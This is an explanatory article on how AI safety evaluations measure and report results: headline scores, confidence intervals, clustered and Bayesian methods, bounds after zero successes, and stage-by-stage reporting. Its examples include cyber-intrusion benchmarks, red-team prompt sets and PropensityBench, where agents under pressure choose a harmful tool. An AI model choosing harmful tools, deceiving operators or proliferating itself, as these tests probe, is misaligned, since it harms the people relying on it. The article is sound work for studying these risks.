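# Reporting Uncertainty and Component Results in AI Safety Evaluations

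## What does a safety evaluation's headline score combine?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system could do serious harm. It might test whether the system can break into a company's network, or whether it will deceive its operators when deception helps it finish a job. Developers, government institutes and outside testers run these evaluations, and people usually quote the result as one number, the headline score. This may be a success rate ("the agent completed 10% of the attacks"), a safety score out of 100 or an estimate of expected harm.

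To produce a safety evaluation's headline score, evaluators choose the tasks, decide how many attempts and which tools the system gets, define what counts as success, and average the results. Other choices would have produced a different score for the same system. Because averaging removes detail, two systems with the same headline score can pose very different risks.

### Tasks, attempts, a scoring rule and an average

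*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and what effects it has, including experiments on human users. Developers and safety researchers usually use "evals" more narrowly, to mean automated tests on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines a test item as one question or problem and a trial as one attempt at it. An item can be a multiple-choice question on virology or a simulated server with a flaw for the model to find. The evaluator often gives the model each item several times, because its answers vary between attempts even when the evaluator sets sampling randomness to zero. A scoring rule then converts each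 attempt into a pass or a fail. A program may check the answer, or a human expert or a second language model may grade it against written criteria. The score is the average of these results across all items and attempts. In an example from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, ISED, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. It scores 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% to account for chance in which questions were on the test.

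A safety evaluation's headline score usually measures a model together with the system around it. Many safety evaluations test agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, attributes an agent's score to the combination of the base model, the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic around it), the available actions, the stopping rule, the checker that determines success and the resource budget. A claim about the model alone needs more evidence, such as tests of several models in each scaffold and several scaffolds with each model.

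Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts much the same point as an equation. Stripped of its subscripts, it reads

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where Y is the observed score, θ is the underlying ability of the model at that date, p is the prompting or agent protocol, r is the budget for running the model, j is the judge and ε is error. The function h itself changes with the benchmark and its version. Costa does not fit this equation to data and offers it only as an accounting identity, but it is a useful one. A reader who sees Y rise cannot tell from Y alone whether θ rose or somebody doubled r.

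An evaluation boundary is the set of choices that determine what an evaluation measures: the start and end points, the tasks, the attempts, the compute budget, the tools and the rule for success. Start and end points are easy to overlook. A test of network intrusion can start outside the network or with a stolen password, and it can end when the agent gets in or only when it has copied the data out. These are all reasonable tests of "hacking", but the same agent will score differently on them.

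### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some evaluations measure capability and others measure propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A failed test is therefore weak evidence of inability when the tester put little effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and compute to bring out an ability. A propensity is how likely a system is to behave in a certain way when it could behave in several.

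Capabilities and propensities need different formulas. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model in educational testing, in which the chance of passing an item is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of passing. With a propensity, either too much or too little can cause failure, so the paper multiplies a curve that rises at the lower edge of an ideal band by one that falls at its upper edge. One of its items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. An over-cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the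 1% chance of $500.

A single propensity rate therefore depends heavily on which situations the tester included, a criticism that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make of most existing measures. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful, so that the choice would not depend on skill. They told the agent that the tools achieved the same end and warned it about the consequences of the harmful one. Calls to the safe tool then returned errors, and messages about deadlines or scarce resources added pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini had a score of 15.8% for choosing the harmful tool when the tool's name revealed the harm. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function and the warning the same, the score rose to 59.3%. A tester who used each kind of name half the time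 would have reported about 38%, which doesn't describe the model's behaviour in either condition. None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, because the test deliberately blocks the safe tool.

### Three uses and three estimands

An estimand is the quantity that a reported number is supposed to estimate. The estimand matters because people commonly use a headline score to test a model against a risk threshold, compare models, or follow a trend, and a score that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly.

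A developer or regulator sets a risk threshold in advance, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards or stays unreleased. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a provider repeats its risk assessment until every risk it has identified is acceptable, according to a summary by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. The code also requires elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). So the quantity to estimate is roughly what a determined and competent person could get out of the system. The average over single attempts is a poor guide to that. As ISED points out, someone bent on misuse may put the same question in hundreds of different ways, and one success can be enough. If attempts were independent,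 a 10% chance of success per attempt would become 88% over twenty. Attempts are seldom independent, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, but the effect is large in real data too. On tau2-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, Huang found that counting success in any of four attempts raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points over a single attempt.

Underestimating a model's capability is especially harmful when a threshold determines whether the model is tested further. JRC, the European Commission's research service, recommends the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations only for models that meet a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk domains. This is a sensible way to save money, but a low score on the cheaper capability test can keep a model from getting those evaluations.

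When comparing systems, the difference between their scores matters more than the absolute level. The conditions must be fair, but it is not obvious what fairness requires. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but allows the prompts to differ if the aim is to see each model at its best. Even then, the question must be more precise. Huang compares two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, with success rates of 0.792 and 0.788. The first solved two more tasks, but that does not establish which would do better if every software repository in the set counted equally. Huang's procedure, which ignores gaps under two points, could not separate 39 of the 45 possible pairs in the top ten.

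*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that the same percentage of correct answers can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the data don't show whether they differ in generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a score want generalized accuracy, though I suspect they haven't deliberately chosen it.

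A buyer or a regulator will usually care about generalized accuracy, since nobody deploys a model to answer the benchmark.

Scores can show a trend only if the measurement scale stays the same. One much-quoted trend uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. The research organisation METR publishes these horizons and has revised the test behind them. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope between the two versions on a logarithmic scale would be 1. Costa estimates a slope of 1.206, which would turn a fourfold gap between two models on the old version into a gap of about 5.3 times on the new one. The exact slope deserves little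 weight, because the sample is small and the confidence interval (1.021 to 1.390) comes close to 1, but the result is still a reason not to splice the two series together with a simple correction.

The demands also conflict. Testers checking a model against a threshold should use the best elicitation they have this year, but better elicitation distorts a trend, because scores would rise even if models did not improve. This conflict is a good reason for evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run the test, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records as a consensus among the network's members.

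### Two things called decomposition

When evaluators talk about decomposing a result, they can mean splitting the result into components that they measure separately, or splitting the uncertainty about it into its sources. A report can do either without the other. For example, it can list five success rates with no error bars, or give one total with a full account of why it might be wrong.

Components come in two arrangements. In an intrusion, the agent must find a weakness before it can exploit it, and must exploit it before it can steal anything. Each of these is a stage, a component with a fixed place in a sequence that leads to a final outcome. The end-to-end success rate is the share of complete runs, begun at the start of the task, that reach that outcome. The conditional success rate of a stage is the success rate among runs that passed every earlier stage. For two stages measured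 on the same runs,

end-to-end rate = first-stage rate × second-stage rate among runs that passed the first

and this is true by definition.

Other components are parallel. PropensityBench covers cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model copying or deploying itself without oversight), biological security and chemical security, and a model does not pass through one of these to reach the next. No mathematical identity relates the four results to a total. Combining them into a single figure, called a composite score, requires choosing a rule, such as a weighted mean or the worst of the four.

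Separately, a score's uncertainty can be split by source, as an example from NIST shows. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", word problems about simple tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On the penguin problems, the models answered repeated questions more consistently, and more of the variation was between questions. On the fallacies, their answers to the same question varied more. An imprecise estimate therefore calls for a different remedy on each test, even though the averages match. More attempts per question reduce the uncertainty from inconsistent answers, but the uncertainty from differences between questions can only be reduced by adding questions.

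Both of those sources belong to sampling uncertainty, which arises because testers observe only some tasks and some runs. Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the input values used to calculate a combined figure, such as a guess at how many people would attempt an attack, and running the model more often does not improve that guess. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) adds that generative models are also sensitive to small changes in wording, to context and to the strategy for running them. A larger sample under one fixed set-up does not measure that sensitivity.

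### The same total, two different risks

Two models can have the same end-to-end success rate but different success rates at each stage of an attack. Suppose an attack requires a model to get into a network and then copy out the protected data. Over 1,000 runs, Model A gets into 100 networks (10%) and copies the data from all of them. Model B gets into about 316 networks (32%) and copies the data from about 100 of those (32%). Both models have an end-to-end success rate of about 10%.

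| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: get in | 10% | 32% |
| Second stage, among runs that got in | 100% | 32% |
| End to end | 10% | 10% |
| End to end, with a tool that solves the first stage | 100% | 32% |
| End to end, with a tool that solves the second stage | 10% | 32% |

Now somebody publishes a tool that gets any user into the network. Model A goes from 10% to 100% and model B from 10% to 32%. If the tool solves the second stage instead, A gains nothing and B again reaches 32%. (This assumes that the tool leaves the other stage's rate alone. It might not: the networks that A entered unaided may have been the badly defended ones, where finishing was easy as well.)

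This weakens all three uses of the score. Both models pass a 20% risk threshold with the same apparent margin, although a single outside development would raise A's rate to five times the threshold. The models also tie when compared with each other. Anyone who extends the trend from the total will miss that a gain of ten percentage points at the first stage doubles A's rate to 20% but raises B's only to about 13%.

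Where a test begins and ends affects the headline score as much as its stages do. If an evaluator had started the test inside the network, reasoning that stolen passwords are cheap, they would have reported 100% for A and 32% for B from the outset, without a new tool or a change in either model.

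## How uncertain is a single evaluation score?

If an evaluator repeated a test with new runs and a new sample of similar questions, the score would differ slightly. The standard error measures this chance variation. It is roughly how far a score typically falls from the average of many repeats.

Much of the current advice on calculating it goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, treats the n questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions. For pass-or-fail answers with a pass rate of s,

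standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 200 attack tasks. Its score is 30%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points and the interval runs from about 24% to 36%. A developer with a risk threshold of 35% can't be confident that this agent is below it. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many tasks.

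The "95%" means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. An error bar of one standard error either side of the score would contain it only about 68% of the time. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that AI companies usually plot these shorter bars, if they plot any, and often leave them unlabelled. The only 95% intervals Arawjo came across were on METR's chart of time horizons.

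### Clustered questions and paired comparisons

The formula above assumes that every question adds independent information. Often it doesn't. An intrusion test might set twenty tasks on one simulated network, and an agent that can't find its way around that network will fail all twenty. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such cases. To the square of the ordinary standard error, the evaluator adds

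(1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If the questions in a group tend to pass and fail together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If they always do, each group counts as a single observation.

Accounting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that it roughly tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. This is equivalent to having about one-ninth as many questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

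Evaluators can also get clustered intervals from a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the collected results, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of models' research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, so ignoring the groups would have overstated the scores' precision. But the models' ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

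Comparing two models on the same tasks calls for a paired analysis, which takes the difference between the models on each task and calculates the standard error of those differences. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. Both solve 70, neither solves 18, only A solves 10 and only B solves 2, so A scores 80% and B scores 72%. The paired analysis gives a difference of 8 points, plus or minus 6.6. This interval excludes zero, so A's lead is distinguishable from chance. Combining the models' separate standard errors would instead give an interval of plus or minus 11.8 points, which includes zero. Most of the uncertainty in that wider interval concerns how hard the tasks happened to be, but both models faced the same tasks.

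Pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two models' scores. This covariance is usually positive because different models tend to score poorly on the same questions, so Miller calls the reduction free. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

Even with pairing, a test needs many questions to detect a small difference. If the two models' scores have that correlation and are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller's sample-size formula requires about 727 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. If the models' answers to the same question also vary between attempts, a test with 198 questions and one answer to each could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points. Ten answers per question would lower that to about 6.8 points.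 (Miller prints 969 questions and 7.5 points because he takes the variance of the paired difference on one question as 1/9, where his formula gives 1/12.) Many agentic safety tests are even smaller, so when they find "no significant difference" between an old model and a new one, the new model could still be considerably more capable.

### Fixed questions or a wider population

A single formula combines the two sources of sampling uncertainty, differences between questions and inconsistent answers to the same question. For a test of n items with K runs on each, the variance of the mean score is

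(variance between items + mean within-item variance / K) / n

For an item that the model solves with probability p, the within-item variance is p(1 − p). In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) separate the same two sources of variance for agents and call them task heterogeneity and execution noise. They also estimate the uncertainty of other metrics, such as the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

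NIST's report AI 800-3 (February 2026) explains that whether the formula should include the between-item term depends on the quantity being estimated. The term drops out for benchmark accuracy because the items are fixed, so their differences in difficulty add no uncertainty. Generalized accuracy requires the term because a different draw of items might have been harder.

Suppose a model is run five times on each of 100 test items. It solves half of the items 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so its mean score is 70%. Each item's success rate is 0.2 away from that mean, so the variance between items is 0.2² = 0.04. The mean within-item variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. Dividing this by the five runs gives 0.034.

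For benchmark accuracy, the standard error is √(0.034/100), or 1.8 points, and the 95% interval is about 3.6 points either side of 70%. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is √(0.074/100), or 2.7 points, and the interval is about 5.3 points either side. If a risk threshold stood at 65%, only the first interval would lie wholly above it. An evaluator who treated all 500 runs as independent would get an interval of 4.0 points either side, which is wrong for both kinds of accuracy.

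The table shows how the two intervals change across different ways of running the test, with the same mix of easy and hard items throughout.

| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 run each | ±8.1 points | ±9.0 points |
| 100 items, 5 runs each | ±3.6 points | ±5.3 points |
| 100 items, 50 runs each | ±1.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 500 items, 1 run each | ±3.6 points | ±4.0 points |

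More runs per item can make the interval for benchmark accuracy arbitrarily narrow, but with these 100 items the interval for generalized accuracy never falls below ±3.9 points. With a fixed budget of 500 runs, running 500 items once each is better than running 100 items five times each, though building 400 more realistic attack tasks may cost far more than the runs. With only one run per item, however, the evaluator can't estimate how much of the variance lies within items, and so can't calculate the interval for benchmark accuracy.

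Miller advises against removing the inconsistency by setting the model's sampling randomness to zero, unless people will use the model that way, because this can change what the evaluation measures. In one of his examples, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 100% across questions. Making it always give its most likely answer raises the expected score from 67% to 75% and multiplies the variance between questions by about five.

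NIST applied the two definitions of accuracy to 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). In the published plots for GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but intervals of very different widths. The common formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gave much wider intervals than benchmark accuracy required. It was valid for generalized accuracy, but running each question several times gave narrower intervals.

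A generalized linear mixed model narrowed them further. This kind of model estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together, and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. The extra precision depends on the assumed distribution being about right. The estimates also gave NIST a reason to examine the benchmark itself, because the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI systems.

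Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity to estimate when the test covers everything of concern, such as a complete list of twelve requests that a model must refuse. Otherwise, safety evaluators should report the wider interval. That interval is also imperfect because it treats the items as a random sample, whereas experts usually write or select safety tasks by hand. The "population" is therefore something like the tasks those experts might equally well have written.

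### When data are scarce

Standard errors of this kind work best with plenty of data. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) give a rule of thumb of 20 to 30 data points per group, and note that a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Their team at the UK's AI Security Institute built HiBayES, a method and software package that analyses such results with hierarchical Bayesian models.

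A hierarchical model estimates scores for related groups of tasks together, so each group's estimate also draws on results from the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks across many categories of hacking, but solves all three tasks in one small category, for a score of 100%. If the results in the other categories carry as much weight as ten tasks, the pooled estimate for the small category is (4 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 54%. If the agent had solved 30 out of 30 tasks instead, the estimate would be 85%, because a lower proportion of the weight would come from other categories. The model estimates how much weight to give the other categories from how much the categories differ.

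A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a stated distribution of plausible values, and updates it with the data. This gives a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the prior and the model are right. The analyst can also calculate the probability that a system exceeds a risk threshold. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a solution to a problem with fixed thresholds. With a limit of 25%, it would be unreasonable to regard a model at 24.9% as harmless and one at 25.1% as dangerous.

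When data are plentiful, the choice of method may hardly matter. HiBayES compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks with between 257 and 3,498 questions, and its hierarchical model suggested differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests. The choice of method mattered more for an overall average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because there were over five times as many reasoning questions, while the hierarchical model put the overall figure midway between the two domain scores. HiBayES describes the pooled figure as an overestimate. That is true only if the two domains should count equally, which is a choice of estimand that the evaluator has to make because it can't be settled statistically.

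On most tasks in GAIA, an agentic benchmark for AI assistants, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A standard binomial model handles this pattern poorly, so the team used a beta-binomial model, which allows each task its own success probability and fitted the data better. If a model always passes or always fails a task, the within-item variance is zero, and repeating the task adds no information after the first run.

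Critics usually target priors, and Luettgau and colleagues reply that an explicit assumption can at least be scrutinized. Their own priors deserve some scrutiny. They call them mildly informative, but in the coding and reasoning example, one prior places each domain within roughly 0.1 of the average on the log-odds scale, or two to three percentage points near a score of 50%. The observed domains differed by 1.8 on that scale. The prior had little effect because there were thousands of answers, but with thirty per domain, it would have removed most of the difference between the two estimates.

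This pull can be dangerous in a safety test. If an agent is exceptionally good at one kind of attack, partial pooling will lower the estimate for that attack towards the agent's mediocre average until enough data accumulate. The three-out-of-three category above might be a lucky streak or the most important result in the evaluation. Reporting only "54%" hides both possibilities, so the raw count belongs beside the pooled estimate.

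HiBayES also has a questionable rule that declares two models equivalent when one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model that has attempted three tasks has such a wide interval that many other models' intervals would fit inside it. The rule would then count a lack of data as evidence that the models perform equally well.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compared four ways of calculating intervals: simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap over single items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. The first two methods ignore the grouping of the data, and they gave biased estimates that could make models appear to differ when they did not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially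 with the amount of data. The hierarchical models were the most stable on the agentic benchmark. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

This is good evidence that grouping matters, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian method in particular, because a strong prior makes estimates stable whether or not they are correct. The comparison probably also comes from the developers of HiBayES. Its models are part of the HiBayES software, and ICML's workshop programme *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists all five developers as co-authors of a paper.

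*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a related approach for a single system. It fits a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, to the tasks' success rates. With five trials per task, the fitted mixture closely matched results from 80 trials per task. The method therefore needs far fewer runs, but it doesn't reduce the number of tasks an evaluator needs to generalize beyond the test.

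### No successes in ten runs

Tests of dangerous capabilities often end without a single success. The ordinary formula then gives an interval with no width, because s(1 − s) is 0 when s is 0. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead, which keeps a sensible width at 0% and 100%. ISED's interval of 74% to 89% for 83 correct answers out of 100 matches Wilson's formula.

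The ordinary 95% interval is very unreliable for small samples. If an agent's true success rate is 10% and it gets three runs, it will fail all three 73% of the time, and the evaluator will then report 0% with no uncertainty. Over many such tests, the interval would contain the true rate only 24% of the time.

For zero successes there is also an exact limit that is easy to derive. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

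upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs this is 0.259, so an agent that fails all ten may still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence. One-sided means that the whole 5% risk of error is on the high side. The exact two-sided interval reaches 31%. In larger tests the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the true rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
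|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | less than 0.01% |

By the same arithmetic, a model that refuses ten out of ten harmful requests may have a true refusal rate as low as 74%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied this reasoning to eight public sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful output. If a model produces harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts, a test using the 313 prompts in one set, StrongREJECT, would find none 73% of the time. An evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, but the largest of the eight sets has 2,100. Whether a rate of one in 1,000 matters depends on how the model is used, though it probably does for a model that answers millions of questions a day.

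The formula requires the number of independent trials, which is often hard to determine from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded.

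Which of these counts to use depends on the question. Suppose an agent fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks. Treating the 300 attempts as independent trials gives an upper limit of 1% on its success rate per attempt. But only ten observations bear on the share of similar tasks it could solve within 30 attempts, so the upper limit there is 26%. Reporting only "0%" is worse, because readers can't calculate a limit without the number of trials, and the figure may have been rounded down from 0.4%.

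*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is a good example of how to report a zero. It tested an evaluation method for false alarms and found none among 20 components. It then compared the upper limit on the false-alarm rate, 13.9%, with a tolerance of 20% set in advance, and claimed only that the rate was below this tolerance for components of the kind sampled. Zeros cause a further problem in multi-stage evaluations, because an agent that never passes an early stage provides no data about the later ones.

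### What the interval leaves out

These intervals describe the test as the evaluator ran it. If the evaluator put little effort into elicitation, more runs will give a more precise estimate of a number that is too low. In the GAIA experiment, Luettgau and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini did better at every level of difficulty with a higher reasoning setting. An interval from the lowest setting may therefore lie well below what the model could do at the highest.

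Evaluators can include some of these choices in the interval by varying them. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* treats different prompt templates as if they were test items and estimates how much performance varies between them. This captures sensitivity to wording among the templates tested, but can't account for a better prompt that nobody tried.

Faulty grading has a similar effect. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time, but the grading program marks a quarter of its successes as failures. The measured rate will be about 30%. After 10,000 independent runs, the interval will extend less than one percentage point either side of 30%, and the true rate of 40% will be far outside it. Unusually, *MemEye* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, states that its intervals cover the sampling of questions but not uncertainty from the model that grades the answers or from that model's instructions.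 An evaluator can estimate grading errors separately by having people check a random sample of the grades.

The tasks may also fail to represent the risk. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton University researchers, mentions a growing number of field reports of AI agents performing worse in real use than on benchmarks. Safety tests can also underestimate what agents can do in real use, for example if real networks are easier to attack than the simulated ones.

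D'Oro and colleagues show that a precise score can measure the wrong thing. They recorded a leading model's successful actions on two benchmarks of computer use and wrote a small script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without checking the screen. The script scored 71.1% on OSWorld and 41.5% on MobileWorld, compared with the model's 70.6% and 32.7%. Each task in those benchmarks always starts from the same state, so a memorized sequence works as well as skill at using a computer. The team then built a benchmark in which the data, appearance and starting screen vary, and there the model scored 45.7% and the script 6.9%. More runs of the script on OSWorld would only have narrowed the interval around its 71% score.

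## When should results be reported stage by stage?

An evaluator should report results for each stage when the end-to-end rate alone would hide something that matters for the decision. This can happen when complete success is so rare that every system scores close to zero, or when one stage stops nearly all runs and leaves the later stages almost untested. It can also happen when a safeguard acts on a single stage, or when the evidence is much better for one stage than for another. For example, a benchmark may cover planning an attack, while estimates of success at carrying it out are guesswork.

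Reports should lead with the end-to-end rate when people mainly care about the final outcome and a system can reach it by several routes. A list of stages describes only one route, so a system that takes another can skip a stage and still do the harm.

### Cumulative and conditional rates

Evaluators can also report a stage's cumulative rate, the share of all runs that passed that stage and every earlier one. Readers who mistake it for the conditional rate may blame the wrong stage for failures.

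*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports cumulative rates for a test of finding and fixing security flaws. An agent gets the source code of a real open-source program and must find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program, and patch the flaw. The initial version had 615 tasks, built from flaws that the programs' developers had already fixed. Each run ended after 90 minutes or $10 of model fees.

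Three automatic checks decide whether a run succeeds: the input must crash the program, the patch must stop that crash, and the program's existing tests must still pass. A fourth, purely diagnostic check shows whether the patch also stops the crash from the flaw that the benchmark's builders had in mind. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each conditional rate is the cumulative rate in that row divided by the cumulative rate in the row above.

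| Check | Cumulative rate | Conditional rate | Runs lost, per 100 started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input crashes the program | 24.9% | 24.9% | 75.1 |
| Patch stops that crash | 21.9% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Existing tests still pass | 19.2% | 88% | 2.7 |
| Patch also stops the intended crash (diagnostic) | 7.6% | 40% | not a failure |

About 93% of the failed runs failed at the first check, so the agent seldom got as far as needing a patch. Someone who saw only the end-to-end rate of 19.2% could easily conclude that the agent writes poor patches. Shi and colleagues used a patch-only version of the test to confirm that patching was not the main problem. In that version, the agent receives a crashing input and the crash log at the start, and Opus 4.5 succeeded on 82.3% of tasks.

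Stage results can also distinguish systems with similar end-to-end rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex had an end-to-end rate of 20.7%, only 1.5 points higher than Opus 4.5, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. On the patch-only test, it scored 58.5%, almost 24 points lower than Opus 4.5. A software maintainer with many crash reports would have good reason to prefer Opus 4.5, but couldn't have learned this from the end-to-end rates.

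The patch-only rate can differ from the conditional rate in either direction. Among runs that had produced a crash, Opus 4.5 passed the next two checks 77% of the time, compared with 82.3% on the patch-only test. GPT-5.2-Codex passed them 69% of the time, compared with 58.5% on the patch-only test. The patch-only test includes flaws that the agent would never have found, and these may be harder to fix. In the end-to-end test, the agent may learn something about the flaw by writing its own crashing input, but doing so also uses part of its budget. An evaluator who wants to multiply stage rates into a total therefore can't simply take them from separate tests.

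Conditional rates are also based on fewer runs. The first rate in the table comes from 615 tasks and has a 95% interval of about 22% to 28%. The rate for stopping the crash comes from only the roughly 153 runs that produced a crash, so its interval is wider, at 82% to 92%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the benchmark takes many tasks from the same few programs.

Some runs failed the first check because they reached the spending cap. Opus 4.5 costs more per unit of text than the other models, and over half of its runs hit the $10 cap. Without the cap, its end-to-end rate was 34.1%. Results for its successor, Opus 4.6, on an expanded set of 920 tasks show that the cap mainly affected finding flaws. Removing it raised the share of runs that produced a crash from 39.7% to 66.3%. Among those runs, the share that went on to a valid patch barely changed, from 95% to 94%.

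### Safeguards and alternative routes

The stages of *CyberGym-E2E* include writing an input that crashes the program, which is useful to an attacker, and writing a patch, which is useful to a maintainer. If a developer added a safeguard that blocked every attempt to write a crashing input, the end-to-end rate would fall to zero, but the patch-only rate could still be 82.3%. A reader who saw only the end-to-end rate would wrongly assume that the model had become useless for defence.

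The end-to-end rate is also too low for assessing misuse. An agent that crashes the program and then writes a bad patch counts as a failure, even though it has completed the part that interests an attacker. The 24.9% crash rate is closer to the relevant figure, but it is not a rate of successful attacks, because turning a crash into a working attack takes further work.

Not every measured event should be treated as a stage, as the drop from 19.2% to 7.6% at the diagnostic check illustrates. Programs often contain several flaws, and an agent may find and fix one that the benchmark's builders didn't have in mind. Shi and colleagues rightly count this as a success. About 60% of Opus 4.5's successful runs were of this kind, and an evaluator who made the diagnostic check compulsory would count them all as failures. The 7.6% figure measures only how often the agent deals with one particular flaw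 without being told where it is.

### Partial credit on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and divides the attack into 32 steps, ending in full control of the network. AISI says that the steps in its ranges form a sequence that starts after the attacker has gained initial access, and that nobody defends the network.

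AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them completed all 32 steps, so the completion rate alone would have shown no progress. With the same computing budget, however, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. This is the best argument for partial credit, which can show that models are improving quickly before any of them completes the whole task.

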